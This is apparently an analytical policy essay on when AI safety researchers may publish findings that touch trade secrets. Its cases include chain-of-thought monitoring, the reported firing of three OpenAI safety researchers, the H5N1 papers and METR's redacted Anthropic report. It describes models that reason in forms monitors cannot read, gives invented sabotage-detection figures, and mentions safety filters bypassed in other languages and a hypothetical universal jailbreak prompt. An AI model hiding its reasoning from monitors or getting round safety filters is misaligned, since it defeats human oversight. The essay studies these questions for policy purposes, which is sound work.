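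The rule is hardest to apply to a model's architecture, the arrangement of components through which it processes information. Most recent models work through a difficult problem by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces this text one fragment at a time, converting its internal numbers into a fragment and then processing all the text so far to produce the next. People or other AI systems can read the text and sometimes detect plans the model shouldn't be making.

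Writing everything out limits how much information the model can carry from one step to the next. A text fragment chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6), while an internal state of 10,000 16-bit numbers can hold 160,000 bits. Much of that capacity may be useless, but the difference is a reason engineers might want to feed the internal numbers straight back into the model instead of text. The resulting model might reason better, but a monitor would have less to read.

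A design that moves a model's reasoning out of visible text is a trade secret if it works and competitors don't have it. It is also a hazard, because reading that text is one of the main ways to notice that a model is misbehaving. In September 2026 safety researchers suspected that OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called a report about the model's technique "confused", but he also warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

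Suppose a researcher plants 100 sabotage attempts in an old model's work and 100 in its replacement's, and the same monitor catches 85 of the first set and 35 of the second (the numbers are invented). Under the rule for chemicals, she could publish both figures as effects. But explaining that the new model skips the text would describe its architecture, which the company would say is part of the recipe.

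One solution is to describe only the general type of technique. The researcher could write that the new model "does part of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read", without saying which components do this or how the company trained them. Readers would learn why the monitor fails and whether a better monitor might help. In 2024, researchers at Meta published a method for making models reason in internal numbers, so the sentence would reveal only that this company uses something similar.

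But that fact may be valuable to a competitor. Engineers often have several promising ideas and too little computing power to try them all, so if they learn that one works in a leading model, they know which to try first. Safety can also be a reason for secrecy, since publishing the news could set off the race that Pachocki warned about. But companies can hardly agree to avoid a dangerous design if nobody may reveal who is using it. Publication would let others check that companies are keeping such an agreement, though a regulator could also check in confidence. The Next Web reports that under the EU's code of practice, companies already file this sort of information with the AI Office, the EU body that supervises the largest models.

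### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute centred on architecture became public on 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to monitor models' chains of thought. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from several AI companies.

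According to the newspaper's later account, which Hindustan Times republished, workers at several AI companies discussed efforts to build more opaque models during the summer. Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood Research's chief scientist at the time, wrote a draft proposal that companies should not build them. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

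Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the records, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI says its head of safety research, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. Korbak says he worried internally that METR would not get enough access.

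On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

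On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's leadership, and each posted an account of the reason the company had given. Forlini (2026) noted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the reasons differ.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
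| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Jasmine Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |

Balesni and Korbak also say that OpenAI's leaders cited their disappearing messages, which Korbak called a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. According to Financial Express, Wang said her phone combined the executive's inbox with her own, and that she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. They and Greenblatt also deny being the source of the story about Astra.

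The three fired employees believe OpenAI's stated reasons were pretexts. In a post that Indian Express (2026) reproduced, Korbak wrote that he thinks OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In their letter, the three urged OpenAI to let outside auditors work inside the company, keep its models monitorable, and tell staff clearly how they may work with outside safety groups.

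OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It also said that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and that it agreed with the letter's recommendations. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that the company did not object to Wang's access to the email. That is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she was given, unless OpenAI objected to how she used that access.

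OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the policies or the further breach of trust. It is also unclear what the information was about. The Wall Street Journal wrote that the company suspected a leak about the internal designs of its models. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure (cited in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). That could mean data centres and networks, and have little to do with how a model reasons. On 29 October twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them, and set a deadline of 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

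Both sides have an interest in how the public sees the dismissals, and the lack of public detail doesn't prove either side wrong. Companies seldom discuss individual dismissals, and OpenAI couldn't show the public that a message contained a secret design without revealing the design. But the researchers can't rebut an accusation that nobody has stated in detail. thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the case could be anything from a pretext for firing whistleblowers to a breach so serious that the company had no choice but to fire them.

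Whether a rule based on the chemicals law would have helped the researchers depends on the missing facts. If one of them had revealed how Astra's components fit together, the exception for recipes would have excluded that disclosure. A statement that a monitor catches less misbehaviour in Astra than in earlier models would have counted as an effect. Balesni's proposal would have needed no exception to trade secret law if he did remove the secrets. The reported conduct took place in private conversations, but a right to publish, read literally, protects only publication. A drafter should say whether the right includes private sharing, because it would be odd to let a researcher tell the whole world about a hazard but not a single expert who might correct her mistakes first.

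Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the law should probably not protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. One reason for his view is that a private group may have no legal duty to keep what it hears secret, although a company can create such a duty by contract. In a comment that Nolan quotes, Bullock wrote that he knew of no law covering these disclosures. He withheld judgment on the firings until more facts emerged.

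### What trade secret law already permits

Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code gives immunity to people who reveal trade secrets to officials or attorneys, but only if they do so confidentially to report suspected lawbreaking. It would not cover a researcher who published a hidden-reasoning design. Even a confidential report might not qualify, because building a model that is hard to monitor may break no law.

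The immunity is deliberately limited to confidential disclosure. Information stops being a trade secret once it is generally known, so immunity for publication would let an employee destroy the secret in order to report a problem. If she tells a federal official instead, the information can remain secret, because it is a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. Court documents that contain the secret must be filed under seal for the same reason.

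The immunity covers only liability under trade secret law. It doesn't itself forbid an employer to fire a researcher, and it's arguable whether it protects her from a claim that she broke her contract. American judges have occasionally recognised a broader privilege. The *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, an influential 1995 summary of the case law, suggests that courts are likely to excuse the disclosure of a trade secret in some circumstances when it is relevant to public health or safety. Relying on that would be very risky for a researcher, because the outcome depends on the nature of the information, how she obtained it and her purpose in disclosing it.

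Article 5 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive is more generous. It requires courts to reject a trade secret claim if the person disclosed the secret in any of these circumstances:

- to exercise the right to freedom of expression and information, including the freedom of the media;
- to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity", provided that the person acted to protect the general public interest;
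- to inform workers' representatives, where they needed the information to do their job;
- to protect a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

None of these requires the disclosure to be confidential, so Article 5 can cover publication. The clause on wrongdoing fits a company that lied about its monitoring better than one that openly chose a risky design. An employee of the second company would have a better argument under freedom of expression. A court would then have to weigh the value of what she told the public against the company's interest in secrecy. She would probably have a much stronger case if she published the monitor's results and a general explanation rather than the source code.

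A researcher deciding whether to publish can't be sure in advance how a court will balance the competing interests under Article 5. The article also blocks only the remedies that the directive itself provides, such as an injunction or damages for the loss of the secret. Whether her employer may dismiss her depends on national employment law and on whether she meets the conditions for whistleblowers. If she does, the EU Whistleblower Directive treats her disclosure of the trade secret as lawful, but that directive applies only to breaches of the rules.

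### Wording the exception

AI companies have begun to write exceptions for confidential information into their agreements with outside evaluators. Anthropic's agreement to give METR staff wide access leaves out "model architectures", on the grounds that such information has a high risk of leaking. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, one of the four, has published terms that let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

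Apollo's terms are close to the chemicals rule, except that a company can ask for the underlying evidence to be removed. The Toxic Substances Control Act treats that evidence as part of the study. Apollo could therefore report that a model's reasoning is hard to monitor but have to leave out the measurements. All three dismissed researchers have criticised the new arrangements as a retreat from the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

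A drafter has three main options for handling disclosures about a model's architecture. The American exception for processes would keep every detail secret unless some authority ordered disclosure. The European exception for information relevant to safety would open up nearly all of it, since almost everything about a model's architecture affects its behaviour in some way. A test of necessity would fall between the two, allowing a researcher to reveal a design feature only as far as readers need it to understand the effect. In the invented experiment, readers need to know that the new model reasons partly in a form people can't read, but they don't need the number of components, the training schedule or the code.

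The necessity test would need to be combined with the chemicals law's procedural rules. The company would have to identify each passage it considers secret, state in writing what harm it expects, and have an official certify the claim. It could not claim as secret a fact that outsiders can readily discover by testing the released model. Under these rules, Korbak, Balesni and Wang would have had a specific accusation to answer, at least in confidence. The rules would also discourage a company from labelling a whole paper a trade secret because one paragraph mentions a design.

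The test is weakest when the general description is itself the valuable secret. If only one company has made hidden reasoning work at scale, one sentence saying so may be worth more to competitors than pages of code, and readers can't interpret the monitor's results without that fact. The rule then has to give priority to either the warning or the secret. The Toxic Substances Control Act gives priority to the warning when the EPA finds an unreasonable risk, but the EPA decides after seeing the whole file, while a researcher acting alone would have seen only her own part of it.

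## Papers that mix a safety finding with material to be withheld

When part of a safety paper should stay secret, the author can cut that part and publish the rest, publish only a summary, publish everything later, or show the full paper to a few selected readers. Governments and journals considered all four options in 2011 and 2012 for two papers on bird flu. A METR report about Anthropic raised the same problem for AI in November 2026, because Anthropic let METR publish its conclusions but removed most of the best evidence for them.

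### What each method keeps and loses

Suppose the paper on the Welsh loophole contains a description of the test, a table of failure rates, and forty questions about nerve agents that the filter let through. Few people would want those questions published online.

With severance, the researcher cuts the questions and publishes everything else. Readers can still judge whether the test was sound and whether the failure rates support the conclusion, although they can't repeat the test exactly. American freedom of information law requires a government agency that withholds part of a record to release any part it can reasonably separate, and the agency normally has to show how much it cut and where. Courts make an exception when the secret and public parts are inextricably intertwined.

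A summary gives the conclusion without the evidence. The researcher might write that the filter "is less reliable in some languages than in English". This protects secrets well and takes only a few minutes, but readers learn very little and have to trust her. If the filter failed in 1 per cent of English trials, her sentence would be true whether the failure rate in Welsh was 2 per cent or 90 per cent.

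Delaying publication allows the whole paper to be published, but its warning comes late. Delay works best when the need for secrecy is temporary. Once the company has fixed the filter, the forty questions are much less useful to a poisoner, unless other companies' filters have the same flaw. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. But some dangers can't be fixed, and a delay with no end date is hard to distinguish from a refusal to publish.

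Under limited release, the full paper goes to people who can act on it, such as a government testing institute and other companies with similar filters. Experts can then check the evidence and fix the problem, but the public can't verify the finding, and people who use the chatbot may never hear about the flaw. Someone also has to choose the readers and stop them from passing the paper on.

An author can combine these methods, for example by publishing the failure rates now, giving the questions to other companies, and releasing them to everyone after a year.

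### The bird flu experiments

By the end of 2011, doctors knew of fewer than 600 people who had caught the H5N1 bird flu virus since 2003, and more than half of them had died. Nearly all had caught it from birds, because the virus hardly ever spread between people. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both teams used ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do.

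Fouchier's team introduced three mutations into an H5N1 virus from Indonesia and infected a ferret with it. They then passed the virus from ferret to ferret for ten rounds. By the end, it could infect ferrets in neighbouring cages through the air. The airborne viruses shared five mutations, the three the team had introduced and two that had arisen in the animals.

Kawaoka's team built a hybrid virus. The gene for its haemagglutinin, the surface protein that attaches the virus to a cell, came from H5N1, and its other genes from the 2009 pandemic flu virus. With four mutations in the haemagglutinin, the hybrid also spread through the air between ferrets. None of the ferrets that caught either team's virus through the air died.

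The finding that an H5N1 virus could become able to spread through the air between mammals was a warning, since some virologists had doubted this was possible. The list of mutations responsible was harder to classify, because health laboratories could use it to spot dangerous strains in samples from birds and patients, and a skilled virologist with bad intentions could use it to build one.

The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature* in 2011. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review them, and announced the board's advice in December. The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the teams to explain the public health benefits of the work and their safety precautions.

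The advice wasn't binding. Bruce Alberts, then the editor of *Science*, said the journal's response would depend heavily on whether the government produced a plan to give the withheld details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

### Why limited release proved hard to arrange

The people who most needed the details worked in many countries. H5N1 was circulating in countries including Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam, and laboratories there were the most likely to see a dangerous mutation first. Indonesia had also supplied the virus that Fouchier's team used. In 2007 it had stopped sharing samples with the World Health Organization (WHO) for a time, complaining that poor countries got too little in return. It would have been very awkward for American officials to refuse Indonesian scientists the results.

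A long list of readers makes a leak likely. If each of 200 readers independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the details within a year (invented figures), the chance that at least one of them will is 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Some of the information was already public, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

In February 2012, the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including both lead scientists, to discuss the papers. The group could not settle who would hold the details, who would decide on requests, or what conditions readers would have to accept. They concluded that it would be better to publish both papers in full after a delay.

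American export controls exempt research that its authors intend to publish openly, so they might need a government licence to send abroad any details they withheld. If a federal agency held those details, someone might be able to get them through a freedom of information request. The Dutch government decided that Fouchier needed an export licence even to send his revised paper to *Science* in Washington. He applied under protest and received the licence in April.

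### The reversal

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further revision. The government accepted the advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

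The board gave several reasons. It concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to misuse the research in ways that would endanger the public, and it had seen new evidence that knowing the mutations could help countries monitor the virus. Fouchier had also made clear that ferrets infected through the air survived, whereas early news reports had described a lethal airborne virus. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter to the National Institutes of Health that officials had designed the meeting to produce this result.

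The delay of about six months therefore improved the papers, but health laboratories had to wait for the list of mutations. In the issue of *Science* that carried Fouchier's paper, another team reported that two of his five mutations were already common in wild bird flu viruses, so some strains might need only three more. The general conclusions alone would not have been enough to work this out.

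No misuse of either paper is known. This is weak evidence that full publication was right, because such an attack would be very unlikely in any given decade, whatever the board had decided.

### Rules based on categories

On the day the board began its second meeting, the US government issued a policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning life sciences research that someone could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm. The policy listed 15 agents and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu, anthrax and smallpox. It also listed seven kinds of effect, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, or changing which species it infects.

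If federally funded research involved a listed agent and could produce a listed effect, officials assessed whether it met the definition. If it did, the funding agency and the researchers agreed on a plan to reduce the risk, which could cover how, when and to whom the researchers would communicate their results. If a plan wasn't enough, the agency could ask the researchers to redact the paper voluntarily, or it could classify the research or withdraw the money. In 2014 the government issued a companion policy that required universities and other institutions to set up their own review panels.

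Reviewers could apply the lists before the first experiment, while researchers could still choose a safer design or plan a paper without the most dangerous details. In the bird flu case, the board had seen the papers only after the teams had finished the work. But the list of agents included no coronaviruses. The government dealt with some of the omissions separately in 2014, when it paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a special review for research that could create potential pandemic pathogens.

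In May 2024 the White House published a single policy to replace these rules, covering a much longer list of agents. It took effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump had signed an executive order requiring his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

A publication right could come with a similar pair of lists for identifying mixed papers early. One would name hazards, such as chemical weapons, and the other would name types of content, such as prompts that defeat a safeguard. The Welsh paper's forty questions would match both lists, and the rest of the paper could be published without further review. The lists would probably miss a paper on how quickly a company is improving its models, since that subject involves neither a weapon nor a way around a filter. Yet Anthropic cut more from a paper on that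 subject than the biosecurity board ever proposed to cut from the virology paper most like the Welsh one.

### METR's report on Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR is an outside organisation, but its paper mixed a safety finding with commercial secrets, as an employee's paper might.

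Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training methods and computing power, internal forecasts, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment for the work but got free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's anonymous summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

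METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear criteria for success. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

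The estimate depends partly on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got between 1.1 and 2.9 with other reasonable methods, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Readers can argue about these explanations because METR published the alternative results.

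METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, to AI, but considers that figure very uncertain. It also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information arrived.

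### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the public version, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed. METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

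Some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they conceal, so METR published a table of the important evidence showing what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that members of the public can't assess this evidence, compare it with other evidence or draw their own conclusions. They have to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal for questions this important.

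The redactions weakened some conclusions more than others. A sceptic can challenge the estimate of 1.9 by questioning the index or the choice of starting date, but has almost nothing to examine in the claim that no major bottleneck is in sight, because Anthropic removed the details. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to fit it together. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the question, but other experts could have tested METR's interpretation.

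The cause of the acceleration matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold is AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. If progress is twice as fast as before, 80 per cent of the increase comes from AI, and the causes simply add up, then AI alone has raised the rate from 1 to 1.8, just short of doubling. With the same share, the result is 2.6 if progress is three times as fast, well past the threshold, and 1.24 if it is only 1.3 times as fast. METR's published range is too wide to show whether AI's contribution reaches the threshold, and readers can't use the redacted evidence to narrow it.

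On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on its observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had said in the safety document for its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But the decision relies partly on forecasts, and the evidence that METR could not describe includes details of forecasts.

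A company can also limit a paper before there is anything to redact. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on that subject, so separating the findings from the withheld material would not have helped.

### Anthropic's reasons

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, responded the day METR published. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work harder to check. He gave two reasons for the redactions. An exact account of what is driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive, and it could also give other developers a "roadmap" for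 going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

A rule on mixed papers would have to treat these reasons separately. Commercial sensitivity is a private interest, and the rule for chemical health and safety studies already limits how much of the underlying data can be kept secret to protect such an interest. The roadmap argument is about public safety and resembles the biosecurity board's first advice on bird flu. The argument is plausible, because a competitor who learned which training method had produced the gains could copy it. But Anthropic would also benefit commercially from slower competitors, so outsiders can't tell from the redactions which reason mattered more.

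The roadmap argument for withholding details also gets stronger as the finding gets more alarming. If AI had sped up Anthropic's research by only 5 per cent, the details would be of little use to competitors and so fairly safe to publish. If it had made research ten times faster, the details would be extremely valuable to competitors, but the public would also have the most reason to check the claim. A rule that accepted the argument without limits would therefore allow the most evidence to be withheld from the most serious warnings.

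McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of its progress in the coming weeks. That would help, but an earlier Anthropic report shows the risk of letting the company write the summary. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the overall factor was above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Brinsa also notes that Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which partly justifies the public wording.

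METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public summary contained no obvious falsehood, but a reader would not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

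Release to a limited audience may be more practical here than it was for bird flu. thezvi suggests that Congress should want to see METR's full report and should subpoena Anthropic, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. The report already exists, and its readers could be a few officials instead of hundreds of virologists. If each of five readers has the same invented 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5 per cent. The officials could check whether the evidence supports the conclusions, although few have the expertise to do so without industry help.

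### How METR has described other redactions

In October 2025, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave it the full text and the redacted version and asked it to comment publicly on the differences. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses the redactions by four criteria:

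- their nature and extent;
- whether the publicly stated reasons for them were sound;
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency;
- whether they affected any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

The cuts were small and covered technical details, such as how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ between generations. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed the marking so that readers could be reasonably sure Anthropic had cut nothing else. METR also agreed that the details were commercially sensitive or open to misuse, and that disclosing them would have added little to transparency or safety.

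Only two kinds of redacted information were material to METR's assessment. One concerned how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Opus 4, which supported METR's view of what Opus 4 could do. The other concerned the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which supported METR's view that the report's argument also applied to Opus 4.1. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this information in the public version. Anthropic then stated there that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4 and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed, but it didn't publish the estimate or the details.

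The following year, METR studied the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May, states that no redacted information from any of the companies was important to its conclusions, except where the report explicitly notes it. This is much more useful than a general warning that a text contains redactions, because readers know which conclusions rest on evidence they can't see.

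A report with no redactions can still give readers little to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an Anthropic report from February 2026, had no specific redactions to comment on. But Anthropic had relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. A statement about redactions should therefore also cover evidence that the author left out from the start, because a company could otherwise avoid criticism for redacting material by never including it.

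Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact another METR review, published in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose this and report that Anthropic made no redactions. They made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but changed no conclusions during the publication review. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that, under later terms for METR staff working inside Anthropic, METR can publish assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

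METR's conclusion in 2025 could still be supported after the redactions because most of the argument did not depend on the redacted material. Readers could see the results of capability tests and alignment audits without knowing how Anthropic filters its training data. The question in November 2026 was how quickly Anthropic is getting better at building models, and much of the best evidence was information about how it builds them.

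### When severance works

Severance works when the finding stands without the method. One test is whether a competent critic who has read only the published part could discover that the finding is wrong. Without the original forty questions, a critic of the Welsh paper could still look for faults in the test's design, recalculate the failure rates, and write new questions in Welsh to see whether the filter stops them.

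Outsiders can repeat the test in this example because the chatbot is on sale. If the filter protected an unreleased model, such as one of Anthropic's internal models, nobody outside the company could repeat the test, and the published part would need more evidence to be convincing. Repeating the bird flu experiment was possible but meant making the virus again, which the biosecurity board wanted to prevent.

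A safety finding can't be separated from the material to be withheld when the method is the evidence. If a researcher claims that a single short prompt defeats every safeguard on every leading chatbot, the obvious proof is the prompt, and without it the claim is only an assertion. The list of bird flu mutations differs slightly because the general conclusion made sense without it, but a laboratory looking for dangerous strains needed the list.

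When a safety finding can't be separated from the material to be withheld, an outside expert can examine the evidence and report whether it supports the finding. METR did this for the public at Anthropic, and it is much better than a company's unsupported word. But in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, six weeks before the report on Anthropic appeared.

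An expert's summary is less useful in AI than in some other fields, for the reason Cotra gives. People who have never seen a lift's cables can rely on an inspector's certificate because engineers agree on how to test a cable. Experts on AI risk still disagree about which tests to use, and they need to see each other's evidence to make progress. Her point applies less to a filter's failure rate, which is fairly easy to define and measure, than to a forecast of how quickly AI will improve.

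The researcher with the universal prompt could also publish a cryptographic hash of her evidence, a short string of characters computed from the full text. Changing even one letter of the text would produce a different string, and for a long enough document nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text. If she releases the evidence a year later, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that she hasn't altered it. This doesn't show that the finding is true, but it keeps her from improving the evidence undetected and lets her disprove any claim by the company that she did.

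A publication right could make it normal to remove the material to be withheld from a mixed paper and publish the rest. The company would have to mark each cut in the text, give a reason for it and set a date when that reason will expire. The author would be allowed to say which conclusions depend on the missing material, as METR did. If the remaining text could not support the finding, the author could either publish the conclusion with a warning that says so or send the full paper to a limited audience until the date arrives.

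The date should depend on the reason for the cut. For the forty questions, it could be the day the company installs a working filter, with a limit of perhaps 90 days so that it can't postpone the repair indefinitely. A training method has no repair date, but its commercial value falls as competitors find equally good methods. If METR is right that Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, Anthropic's secrets may become outdated about twice as fast, which is a reason to keep the period short.

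## Who decides disputed cases

A company that has to give a reason for every cut it makes to a paper can still give a bad one, so someone has to judge the reasons. The judge could be the company itself, an outside evaluator, a regulator, a standing panel of experts or a court. A drafter choosing among them has to consider how much information each can see, how fast it acts and whom it depends on. Each also tends to have its own default rule for what happens to the paper until the dispute is decided.

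| Adjudicator | What it can see | How fast it acts | Whom it depends on | Usual default rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Everything | Days, if it wants to | Its owners and managers | The paper waits |
| Outside evaluator | What the company agrees to show | Weeks or months | The company, for access | Conclusions come out, disputed evidence doesn't |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | Weeks to years | The government | Varies with the statute |
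| Standing panel | The whole disputed text | Months or years | Whoever appoints it | The paper waits |
| Court | Anything relevant, under seal if necessary | Days for a temporary order, often years for a judgment | Neither side | Depends on the temporary order |

### The company itself

The company knows more than anyone else about a disputed paper. Only the company can say whether its engineers have fixed the Welsh loophole or how many users have tried it. It can also answer these questions the same afternoon.

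The company suffers most of the harm if a secret gets out, but little of the harm if the public never hears about a broken filter. Even a fair-minded reviewer on its staff answers to people with that interest in secrecy. Letting researchers appeal to a board member who has no part in launching products would help with petty refusals. But the final say would still be inside the company, and researchers would gain little beyond what ordinary prepublication review already gives them.

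A deadline can make even this kind of review less one-sided. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the CIA's power to check what Victor Marchetti, a former officer, wrote about the agency, but said that the CIA should answer within 30 days and that he could ask a judge to review a refusal.

### An outside evaluator with a right to publish

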